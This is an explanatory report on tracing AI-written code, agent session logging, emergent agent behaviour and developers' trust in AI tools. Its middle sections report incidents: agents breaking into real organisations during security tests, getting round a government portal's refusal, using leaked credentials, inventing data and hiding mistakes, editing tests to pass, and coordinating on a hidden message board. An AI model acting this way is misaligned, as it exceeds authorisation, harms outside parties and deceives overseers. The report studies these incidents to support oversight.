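### Credit lines in commits

Git lets anyone end a commit message with a line naming a co-author, and coding agents use this to name themselves. The line stays with the commit, and anyone can read it without special software. But it is only text, and *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can replace Claude Code's line with any wording they like. The line also covers a whole commit, so it does not show which parts the agent wrote. If a team squashes a pull request into a single commit, that commit combines the agent's code with the developer's corrections.

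Some projects tell agents not to credit AI in commit messages. Zarzycki found that 7.4% of instruction files with rules on commit messages prohibit crediting AI, while 3.5% require it. For pull-request descriptions, more require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). So maintainers may want to know about AI use when they review a change but not want the credit in the project's permanent history.

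A credit line can also be false. In March 2026, a change to VS Code began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by developers who had not used Copilot, as TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports. This happened even to developers who had turned the AI features off, and the line did not appear in the commit window, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer responsible, acknowledged the mistake and turned the setting off by default in version 1.119. Counts of Copilot's commits from that spring will therefore include some made without it.

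### Attribution line by line

*Agent Trace*, a draft specification that Cursor published in January 2026, is more precise. Its records attribute ranges of lines to a human, an AI, both or an unknown source. They can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. To trace a line, a developer uses Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the range containing the line in that commit's record. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, helps to find the lines if someone moves them.

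The hash stops matching as soon as someone edits the lines. Rewriting a project's history can also give old commits new identifiers. The specification leaves each tool to handle this, and it does not define where to store the records. The shortest valid record shows only which lines of which file an AI wrote, and when. The specification has no standard field for the person who authorised the work, though a tool could add one.

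The draft is still rough, and its sample records break its own rule for writing version numbers. The consultancy Thoughtworks placed the draft in its "Assess" category in April 2026 and saw early interest from teams. A small open-source tool, agentdiff, goes further in some respects by storing in the repository a cryptographically signed record of the agent, model, line ranges and part of the prompt.

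### How much AI-written code carries a label

Most studies find few labels on AI-generated code, but none gives a reliable overall rate because nobody knows how much unlabelled AI code exists. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined 14,300 GitHub commits and found that 29.5% explicitly credited AI. It selected commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so it missed developers who never mentioned one, and the rate among all AI-assisted commits is probably lower. Explicit credit appeared in 80.5% of commits involving Claude and 9.0% of those involving Copilot. Claude Code adds a credit line automatically, which may explain much of the gap.

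Developers have a mild incentive not to disclose that they used AI tools. In Kraishan's sample, commits that explicitly credited an AI tool received 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though the reactions were no more hostile.

Disclosure rates are much lower in samples that weren't collected by searching for AI keywords. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at pull requests from 2026 in 11 quantum-computing projects and 8 other scientific Python projects. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of its pull requests. The median for the other group was 4.56%, even though all eight of those projects ask for disclosure. One person can distort such figures, as in one project where a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no lines crediting an AI agent in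 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course, who mentioned AI only in prose.

Other traces suggest that AI use is more common than these rates indicate. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that more than 40% of the projects with some sign of coding agents have no marker on any commit, although some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it.

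Disclosure rules are also patchy. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found that 48.8% of the policies required disclosure and 46.6% gave no guidance. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) explains that disclosure helps reviewers decide how closely to look at a change. Very few projects also ask for the prompts, so a contributor can comply fully and leave no record of the steps that produced the change.

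### Identifying code without a label

Software can tell known agents apart quite well. Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2% at identifying which of five agents submitted a pull request. (F1 combines the share of a detector's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds.) That task assumes an agent submitted the request. Ghaleb's later *AgenTag* addressed the harder task of separating agents' pull requests from people's and scored 0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of each.

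Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the credit lines and tested detectors at the share of agent commits they observed, 5.9%, rather than an even split. Given one agent commit and one human commit, their best detector gave the agent's commit the higher score 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents, and it found about half of the agent commits. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 would be agents' work. The detector would flag about 88 commits, only 29 of them correctly, and miss the other 30 agent commits.

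Some of the apparent false alarms may be unlabeled agent work, since the researchers had to count every commit without a label as human. Even so, it would be unfair to accuse a contributor on this evidence. Horikawa and colleagues describe how the maintainer of a media player rejected a pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could show whether that was true.

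Both studies found that agents can be identified mainly by how they describe their work. Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same repositories. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the best detector rated Claude Code's as more likely to be an agent's only 60% of the time. A developer who writes a short message by hand for an agent's code would remove most of the evidence. Human messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, which makes the remaining difference less useful for detection. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that tools record authorship when they make the commit, in signed data that survives editing and squashing.

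### Logs of the agent's steps

A commit shows the result of an agent's work, so finding out how the agent reached that result requires a session log. In the payment case, the log might show that the agent's first tests failed and that it then changed the tests instead of the code. But an ordinary session log covers only one tool. If the agent calls the shop's test service, which calls a card processor's test system, each system may keep its own log with its own identifiers.

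OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, can connect these logs. It represents a job as a trace made up of spans, each recording one piece of work with its timing and details. The payment fix would be the top span, with the model requests, file reads and test runs as branches beneath it. Spans from the test service could join the same tree. Any component that isn't set up to send spans leaves a gap in the trace, and agent frameworks may describe the same event differently unless they follow shared naming rules.

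In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that builds on OpenTelemetry and maps its records to requirements in the EU's AI Act. Several of them work for the vendor. They stress that recording an action does not prevent it. For example, a shop could have a complete trace of an agent deleting its customer database.

Traccia also makes its log tamper-evident, using hashes. One common way to do this is to include the previous record's hash when calculating the next one:

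hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the record before it, and H is the function that calculates hashes. If someone changes record 5, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of those hashes, so someone else needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. The method also cannot detect events that nobody recorded or records that were false when the software wrote them.

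### Agents on a laptop and agents on a platform

A log that names only an agent doesn't show who gave it the work. GitLab, a service where teams store, test and release code, tries to solve this with what it calls composite identity. According to its *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), the platform links each agent to the person who requested the action and checks that both have permission before granting access. The shop's agent could not open a project that its developer wasn't allowed to see, and the log would name both.

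The link identifies whoever started the work, but that person may not have intended everything the agent did. If a prompt injection in a bug report causes the agent to change an unrelated file, the log would still connect the change to the developer. Nobody requests a scheduled run when it starts, so the organisation has to name someone responsible for it in advance.

In October 2026, GitLab launched a test version of a dashboard that shows which agents ran, who used them and which projects they touched. It covers GitLab's own hosted agents as well as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex on developers' machines, but it doesn't collect information about all of them in the same way.

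GitLab can record the hosted agents' sessions because they run on its platform. An administrator can open a session to see the developer's prompt, the model, the tools the agent called and the project it changed, then download a copy that nobody can alter. To record Claude Code sessions on a laptop, someone has to run a setup command that installs hooks, small programs that report the agent's activity. For Cursor and Codex, the command adds a background job that sends sessions every 30 minutes.

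Machines without this setup would be missing from the dashboard, so a low count could mean that developers rarely use agents or that few have installed the hooks. In an early version of the setup code, GitLab asked the developer for consent and wrote the hooks to the developer's own Claude settings. This respects the developer's choice, but it makes the record depend partly on the person it describes. An employer that needs complete records would have to manage those settings centrally or require staff to use hosted agents for sensitive projects. A half-hour delay matters little to an auditor but is too long for anyone trying to stop a bad session.

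GitLab, which sells a product in this area, surveyed more than 1,500 developers and technology leaders, and 86% agreed that without clear governance, AI-generated code can add to technical debt faster than traditional development does. This shows concern about the problem, but not how many respondents can trace their code.

### Private data, surveillance and volume

A full session log can be as sensitive as the systems the agent used. If the agent read the payment log, the session log may contain another copy of the customers' details, possibly one that more people can open than the original. It may also contain a password that appeared in an error message.

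The shop could keep less data by storing the times, tool names and results for years but deleting the full text after a month unless an incident is under investigation. It could also store a hash in place of sensitive text, as Traccia's design allows. If someone later produces the original file, the hash can confirm that the agent read that version. But a hash cannot recover a file once every copy has been deleted, and an outsider may be able to work out a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches.

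The logs also contain data about employees. GitLab's dashboard links each agent to a developer, which GitLab promotes as a way to know whom to talk to when usage changes. A manager could use the same data to compare how often people ask for help or how late they work. The false Copilot credits showed how such a record could hurt someone. One developer quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved. This was a fear, not a reported dismissal, but an employer relying on the credit line could not easily have told that it was wrong.

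Limiting who can read the logs helps protect staff. GitLab restricts its dashboard to group owners and people with a special role. An employer could go further by reading a session's log only to investigate a particular change, and by telling staff what is recorded. These measures depend on people following them, so they protect staff less reliably than not collecting the data.

The other practical objection is volume. Li and colleagues found one developer who submitted 164 pull requests with agents in three days, almost as many as the 176 they had submitted without agents over three years. Nobody is likely to read every step behind that much work. Naik and colleagues similarly regard raw monitoring data as mostly noise unless something connects it to the organisation's policies.

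A log can be useful even if nobody reads most of it. When customers report rejected orders, the shop can search for the sessions that touched the payment function. For routine review, it could pick out actions such as deletions, changes to payment code and requests the harness refused. Such a review works only if the shop chose sensible categories beforehand, and it could still miss a harmful change to an ordinary-looking file.

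### When the stated reason is not the real one

Many session logs include a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. This reasoning may not give an investigator the true explanation for what the agent did, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the result. Researchers call it faithful if it does. In a common test, they add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer. If the model follows the cue, they check whether its written reasoning shows that it did.

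Buyers have little published evidence for judging whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its frontier safety reports. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue reaches the model, so a score from one setting may not apply in another. For example, a model's reasoning might mention a hint it followed from a chat message but omit one it followed from a project file.

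Unfaithful reasoning can still be worth keeping. An agent that writes "I will skip the failing test" has revealed what it plans to do, even if the reason it gives is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether reasoning is accurate from whether it helps a monitor detect bad behaviour.

The better safeguard is to record the agent's actions alongside its explanations, and to have the harness write the record of actions, since it carries out the tool calls. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, the shop can compare that report with the test results. If the agent attributes the bug to something in the payment log, the shop can check whether the agent ever opened that log.

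A record of an agent's actions is less useful for finding out why it took them. Suppose the agent says it chose a fix because it was the simplest, but the shop suspects an old line in AGENTS.md. The shop can confirm from the log that the agent received the line, but not that the line affected its choice. If the same model snapshot is still available, the shop can run the task several times with the line and several times without it, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

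## Why do agentic platforms do things nobody specified?

Suppose the shop's log shows that its agent deleted duplicate records from the live payment database. The agent may have connected to the wrong database while trying to clean up a test copy, which would be an error. It may have misunderstood the developer, who wrote "get rid of the duplicates" and meant the repeated charges. Or someone may have planted a command in a bug report, which would make the deletion an attack.

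An agent can also do something nobody specified without a slip, a misreading or an attacker. The developer asks the agent to make every test pass. One test keeps failing because of old duplicates in the database, and the harness lets the agent write to that database, so the agent deletes the records to make the test pass. This is emergent behaviour, which nobody specified and which arises from the combination of model, harness, tools and surroundings. It isn't always harmful, but testing the parts separately may not reveal it. In this example, the model couldn't have deleted anything without access to the database, though a model that stops to ask might have used that access safely.

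*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into those in the system (such as its training data), in its context (such as a prompt injection) and in its reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). Emergent behaviour can have causes of all three kinds. To identify these causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. The shop's log would show the deletion, but the shop would also need the permission settings and the failing test to explain it.

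Agentic platforms are especially prone to emergent behaviour because their agents take many steps, use tools with lasting effects, work from incomplete instructions and sometimes influence one another.

### Small risks over hundreds of steps

If each step of a task is acceptable with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that all n steps are acceptable is pⁿ. For 200 steps with p = 0.995:

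0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So an agent that averages only one unacceptable step in 200 would complete about 37% of its 200-step tasks without any.

In a real run, the result of each step goes into the context for the next, so the steps are not independent. Suppose the agent misreads one task in ten at the start and gets 5% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.995 per step, but about 90% of tasks now have no unacceptable steps, while the misread tasks have about ten each. An average error rate is therefore a poor measure of how bad the worst runs are.

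Experiments by Anthropic found that an agent's steps depend strongly on one another. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic replayed one run from points near the harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

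Dependence between a model's decisions also affects whether a run that has gone wrong will end by itself. Anthropic replayed another incident from the point where the model had recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions. If its decisions are closely correlated, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

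If a check catches four in five unacceptable steps before they take effect, and the agent replaces them with acceptable ones, p rises to 0.999 and the share of clean 200-step tasks rises to 82%. But a check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In one incident, the model's reasoning repeatedly described everything around it as simulated. An Anthropic monitor, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of that run's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when researchers removed it.

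### Tools whose effects last

An agent can also recover from a bad step if it can undo it. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards institute NIST, suggests classifying tools partly by whether their actions are reversible and whether the effects linger and compound. An agent that misreads a file can read it again, but it can't take back an email to a customer.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. The more serious reports concern lost data. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, describes complaints from several developers. Some of those deletions may have been plain errors.

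A lasting effect can also change the task itself. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off the target and made the exercise impossible. The model's later actions, including entering an outside organisation's machine, followed from that mistake.

Agents can also leave lasting instructions for themselves. When a long task fills the context, the model may write a summary and continue from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some summaries included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In one example, an agent that could not find historical data proposed inventing plausible values and admitting it only if the user asked. OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in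 2.15% of the summaries it monitored for that model and in 0.27% of those for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

### What the instructions left out

The gym customer probably never thought to say that other people's places were off limits. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so the agent has to infer the limits from the task.

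In Anthropic's four incidents, the exercise was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had also left off the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models.

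| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to plant malicious software where the fictional company would install it, and reached a real public registry | Published the software, which 15 outside machines installed, then used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another attempt |
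| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
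| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model cut off its own target | Took control of an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's information | The model used up its token budget |

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similarincident. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that its automated search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the two affected organisations it had reached by the time of writing had not noticed the intrusions.

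Clearer limits would have made a large difference for Opus 4.7. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company was an established business barely changed the rate (67%), because the model already treated the company as real and as part of the exercise. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

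The models also needed a way to give up. In replays, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

### OpenAI's published cases

Several of OpenAI's cases began with ordinary research questions. The best known is the breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the models were in internal training and evaluation at the time, and apologises for both the access and its response.

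| Case | What OpenAI asked for | What the agents could reach | What they did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Research on public medical spending | The public website, which refused some requests | Got round the refusal, read non-public files and wrote files to a server | OpenAI found it in August while investigating its models' misbehaviour |
| County earnings, May | Earnings figures for a county in California | The internet, including public code repositories | Used an exposed API key without permission, then invented the figures | OpenAI found it ten days later |
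| List of lakes | The names of large lakes, with a browser citation | A programming tool and the internet | Found the answer, then uploaded a file so that it could cite it | OpenAI found it in May |
| Hugging Face, July | Solutions to hard security exercises | Isolated machines with a shared service for installing software | Reached the internet and took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to the discovery |

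OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The breach took place on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the company notified the agency on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. The Australian government is also investigating why its own systems did not detect the intrusion.

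Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for the county and lake cases. In both, the agent was trying to satisfy a reasonable request. For example, the user wanted a citation but had not said the agent could publish a file to create one.

In another case, an outsider noticed the behaviour first. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents had used a public wiki as a message board since 24 May, and that a moderator spotted the traffic in June and began deleting it. Backup pages then appeared, and the editing stopped on 22 June. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had historically treated misaligned behaviour largely as a research question. But it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident from the start.

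As OpenAI cautions, these cases do not show how common such behaviour is. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection based mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

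### Agents that take up one another's goals

The Hugging Face agents were mostly supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their cooperation to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the shared software service asking others for a missing file. Notes like this grew into a message board that outlasted any single run. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from other training, where it does want agents to cooperate.

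An internal team saw signs of the board in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in July did not know about it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had created a new board.

Agents that were stuck posted requests and findings, and began to divide the work. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. Some agents stopped working on their own exercise and gathered credentials for the group. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring also required a particular kind of solution. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not require this, so they gained nothing from the intrusion.

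Messages from other agents could override an agent's caution. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Agents can cause trouble together without conspiring. In another OpenAI case, agents building a spreadsheet could not open one another's files because of a faulty set-up, so they posted the workbook on a public service where they could all download it.

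In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) explain that testing can miss such problems because every agent may pass its own test, but no test includes the other agents' behaviour. They simulated 17 linked agents and found that one failure would affect six agents downstream. That result follows from the links they drew between the agents, so it shows how far a problem could spread but not how agents would behave.

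Anthropic ran a controlled test closer to the real case, using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The simulation included an exercise the model could not solve honestly and a message board where other agents had left notes on how to attack. None of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained towards reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the task's designers did not intend) attacked it in 38% of runs.

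The notes alone were therefore not enough to draw in the production models. But each run had only one live model, and the other agents existed only as notes, so the experiment could not show how a group develops shared goals, or whether a model that ignores a written note would also resist an agent that replies and sets deadlines. Testing that would require running the same group of live agents with and without a way to communicate.

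### The same model in another harness

The harness can affect a model's conduct as well as the quality of its work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of security exercise. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

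OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which mattered more. The phrase "can drop" also suggests that the effect was not always so large. Still, integrators supply their own harness, so they can infer little about how a model will behave in their product from its good conduct in ChatGPT.

A model's good answers in conversation are also weak evidence that it will behave well with tools. Anthropic replayed parts of the internal research model's run and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it went on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. This is strictly consistent, because the question was hypothetical, but a principle against attacking real systems gives little protection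 if the model also decides which systems are real.

Opus 4.7 had a similar gap. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that it had no authorisation. Without being asked, it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

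In both experiments, the researchers asked their questions in the middle of a long task, and the earlier steps may have influenced the answers. A cleaner comparison would give the same model the same situation twice, once in a chat that asks for advice and once with tools that let it act.

### Model, permissions or test set-up?

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had wrongly believed they were in a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit its plan, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

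The set-up can still reasonably be blamed for the four incidents, since none would have happened if the test environment had been sealed off as intended. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies attributed much of the trouble to minor operational mistakes and to tasks that were too difficult or impossible. But accidental internet access cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access deliberately.

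The way to separate the causes is to change one and hold the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up misled the model | Keep the model and add signs that the systems are real | Mythos 5 said far more often that the target might be real (88% of replays, up from about 11%), but acted at about the same rate |
| Permissions were too loose | Block the way out and see whether the model tries to get past | In simulated coding work, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none |
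| The model was misaligned | Keep the exercise and change the model | In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 5 in 12% |

The first result counts against a simple misunderstanding as the explanation, though the set-up did matter. When a message explicitly said that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish its software by the original route. The second result suggests that loose permissions better explain why an attempt succeeds than why the model makes one. The third shows that models differ widely in the same conditions, but the exact rates are uncertain because Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that dismissed the exercise as a simulation was correct.

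Anthropic's training comparison is stronger evidence that the model itself matters. Anthropic started from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy more training in respecting limits and accepting failure. That copy had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic had removed some early training of this kind from Mythos 5, partly because staff found the version without it more usable. It now considers the removal a mistake.

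Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were involved. Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the training runs in May and June, when the agents first learned to use the shared service as a message board.

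The shop could investigate its deleted records in the same way, using a copy of the database. It could run the task several times unchanged, then with an instruction to leave existing records alone, then with read-only access, and finally with a different model. If the instruction alone prevents the deletion, the original request probably wasn't specific enough. If the agent tries to get around read-only access, the shop should worry about the model as well as the permissions.

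## Do users trust each kind of tool as much as it deserves?

Trust in a tool is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with machines, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an edit without reading it. A developer who distrusts the payment fix may still rely on it because customers are complaining and nobody has time to write another.

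Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, means depending on a tool where it isn't good enough. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Under-reliance, which they call disuse, means rejecting a tool that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

They also ask how finely people adjust their trust from case to case. A developer might trust an agent to write documentation but not to change how the shop charges cards, or might trust it less after an update makes it worse. Someone who trusts "the AI" equally on every task will trust it too much or too little on some of them, even if their trust is right on average.

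### One hundred suggestions

Suppose an editor plugin makes 100 suggestions, and 80 are right. One developer accepts all 100. A second reads each one and accepts 70 of the right suggestions and 5 of the wrong ones. A third knows that the plugin is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 suggestions at random.

| | Accepts all | Reads each one | Accepts 80 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 80 | 70 | 64 |
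| Wrong suggestions accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Right suggestions rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 85 | 68 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are right | 80% | 93% | 80% |

The third developer's acceptance rate equals the plugin's reliability, yet this developer makes the most mistakes. An employer therefore needs to know which suggestions people accepted, as well as the acceptance rate, to judge calibration.

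The second developer makes only five more correct decisions than the first, so whether the reading was worthwhile depends on how long it took and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose a wrong suggestion takes ten minutes to fix later, and a right one rejected by mistake takes half a minute to retype. Reading saves 150 minutes by keeping out 15 wrong suggestions, but retyping the 10 right ones takes 5 minutes. Reading therefore saves time overall if it takes less than 87 seconds per suggestion. In a prototype that the shop will throw away next week, accepting everything may be sensible. In the payment function, where one mistake could charge thousands of customers twice, much slower checking would be worthwhile.

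### The cues on each surface

Users rarely know whether an answer is right when they decide to accept it, so they go by cues, and these differ by surface.

| Surface | What the user sees | How well it tracks correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Fluent prose and a confident explanation | Poorly, since a model can write a wrong answer just as fluently |
| Code editor | Code that matches the project's names and style, with no error marks | Partly: automatic checks catch a misspelt name but not a faulty rule |
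| Assistant built on an API | The name and branding of the company whose site it is on | Hardly at all |
| Agentic platform | Passing tests and a finished pull request | Tests: well, if they cover the fault and the agent didn't write them; the description: poorly |

Explanations are a particular problem in chat. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations could make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right. A link to a source is a better cue, but only if the user opens it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

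Suppose an editor plugin suggests code that treats two payments as duplicates if the customer and the amount match. The code uses the shop's own variable names and runs without errors. But a customer who buys two identical gift cards a minute apart would pay for only one.

Unlike fluent prose, passing tests are evidence that code works, but only in the cases they cover. An agent could submit the same faulty rule with a test that sends one payment twice and expects one charge, and the test would pass. A test with two genuine orders for the same amount would fail, but the reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

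Looking over the output is an unreliable check too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* also cites studies of programmers who analyse data, which found that inspecting results by eye sometimes catches errors and sometimes makes people overconfident in wrong results.

### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 14,304 people in its *Developer Survey 2026* how much they trusted AI output in their work. The largest group, 48.0%, trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and the same share trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trusted it even for important decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.

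Stack Overflow adds the first four groups together and reports that more than 87% have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that rise probably comes from the change of question. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the tools' accuracy, and *Stack Overflow: Stark Increase in Developers’ Distrust of AI Tools* (Shein, 2025) reports that 46% expressed distrust. The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools is easier to compare between years, and it rose only from 60% to 62%.

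It makes sense to trust output that can be checked if people then check it. In a survey by Sonar, a code-review company, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. Developers who do not fully trust the code may still trust it a lot, and automated tests may catch some of the errors in code they don't review. Still, the gap suggests over-reliance. Effort may be one reason, since 38% said that AI code took more work to review than a colleague's, and people tend to rely on an AI more when checking it takes more effort.

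Developers are also willing to hand more work to AI than they were a year earlier. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026) reports on surveys by JetBrains, which makes code editors. The share of developers willing to let AI write application code rose from 18% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, and the share willing to let it write tests rose from 55% to 75%. Fewer (43%) would leave code review entirely to AI. The tools improved a great deal over that year, so the increased willingness may be reasonable. Finding out would require measuring how reliable the tools were on the same kinds of work at both dates.

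Less experienced developers are more likely to consider AI's solutions better than their own. In another JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought so, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Both groups could be right, because a beginner's own code is usually weaker, but beginners have difficulty recognising when the AI is wrong.

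Attitudes toward automation can also be a poor guide to who will miss its errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

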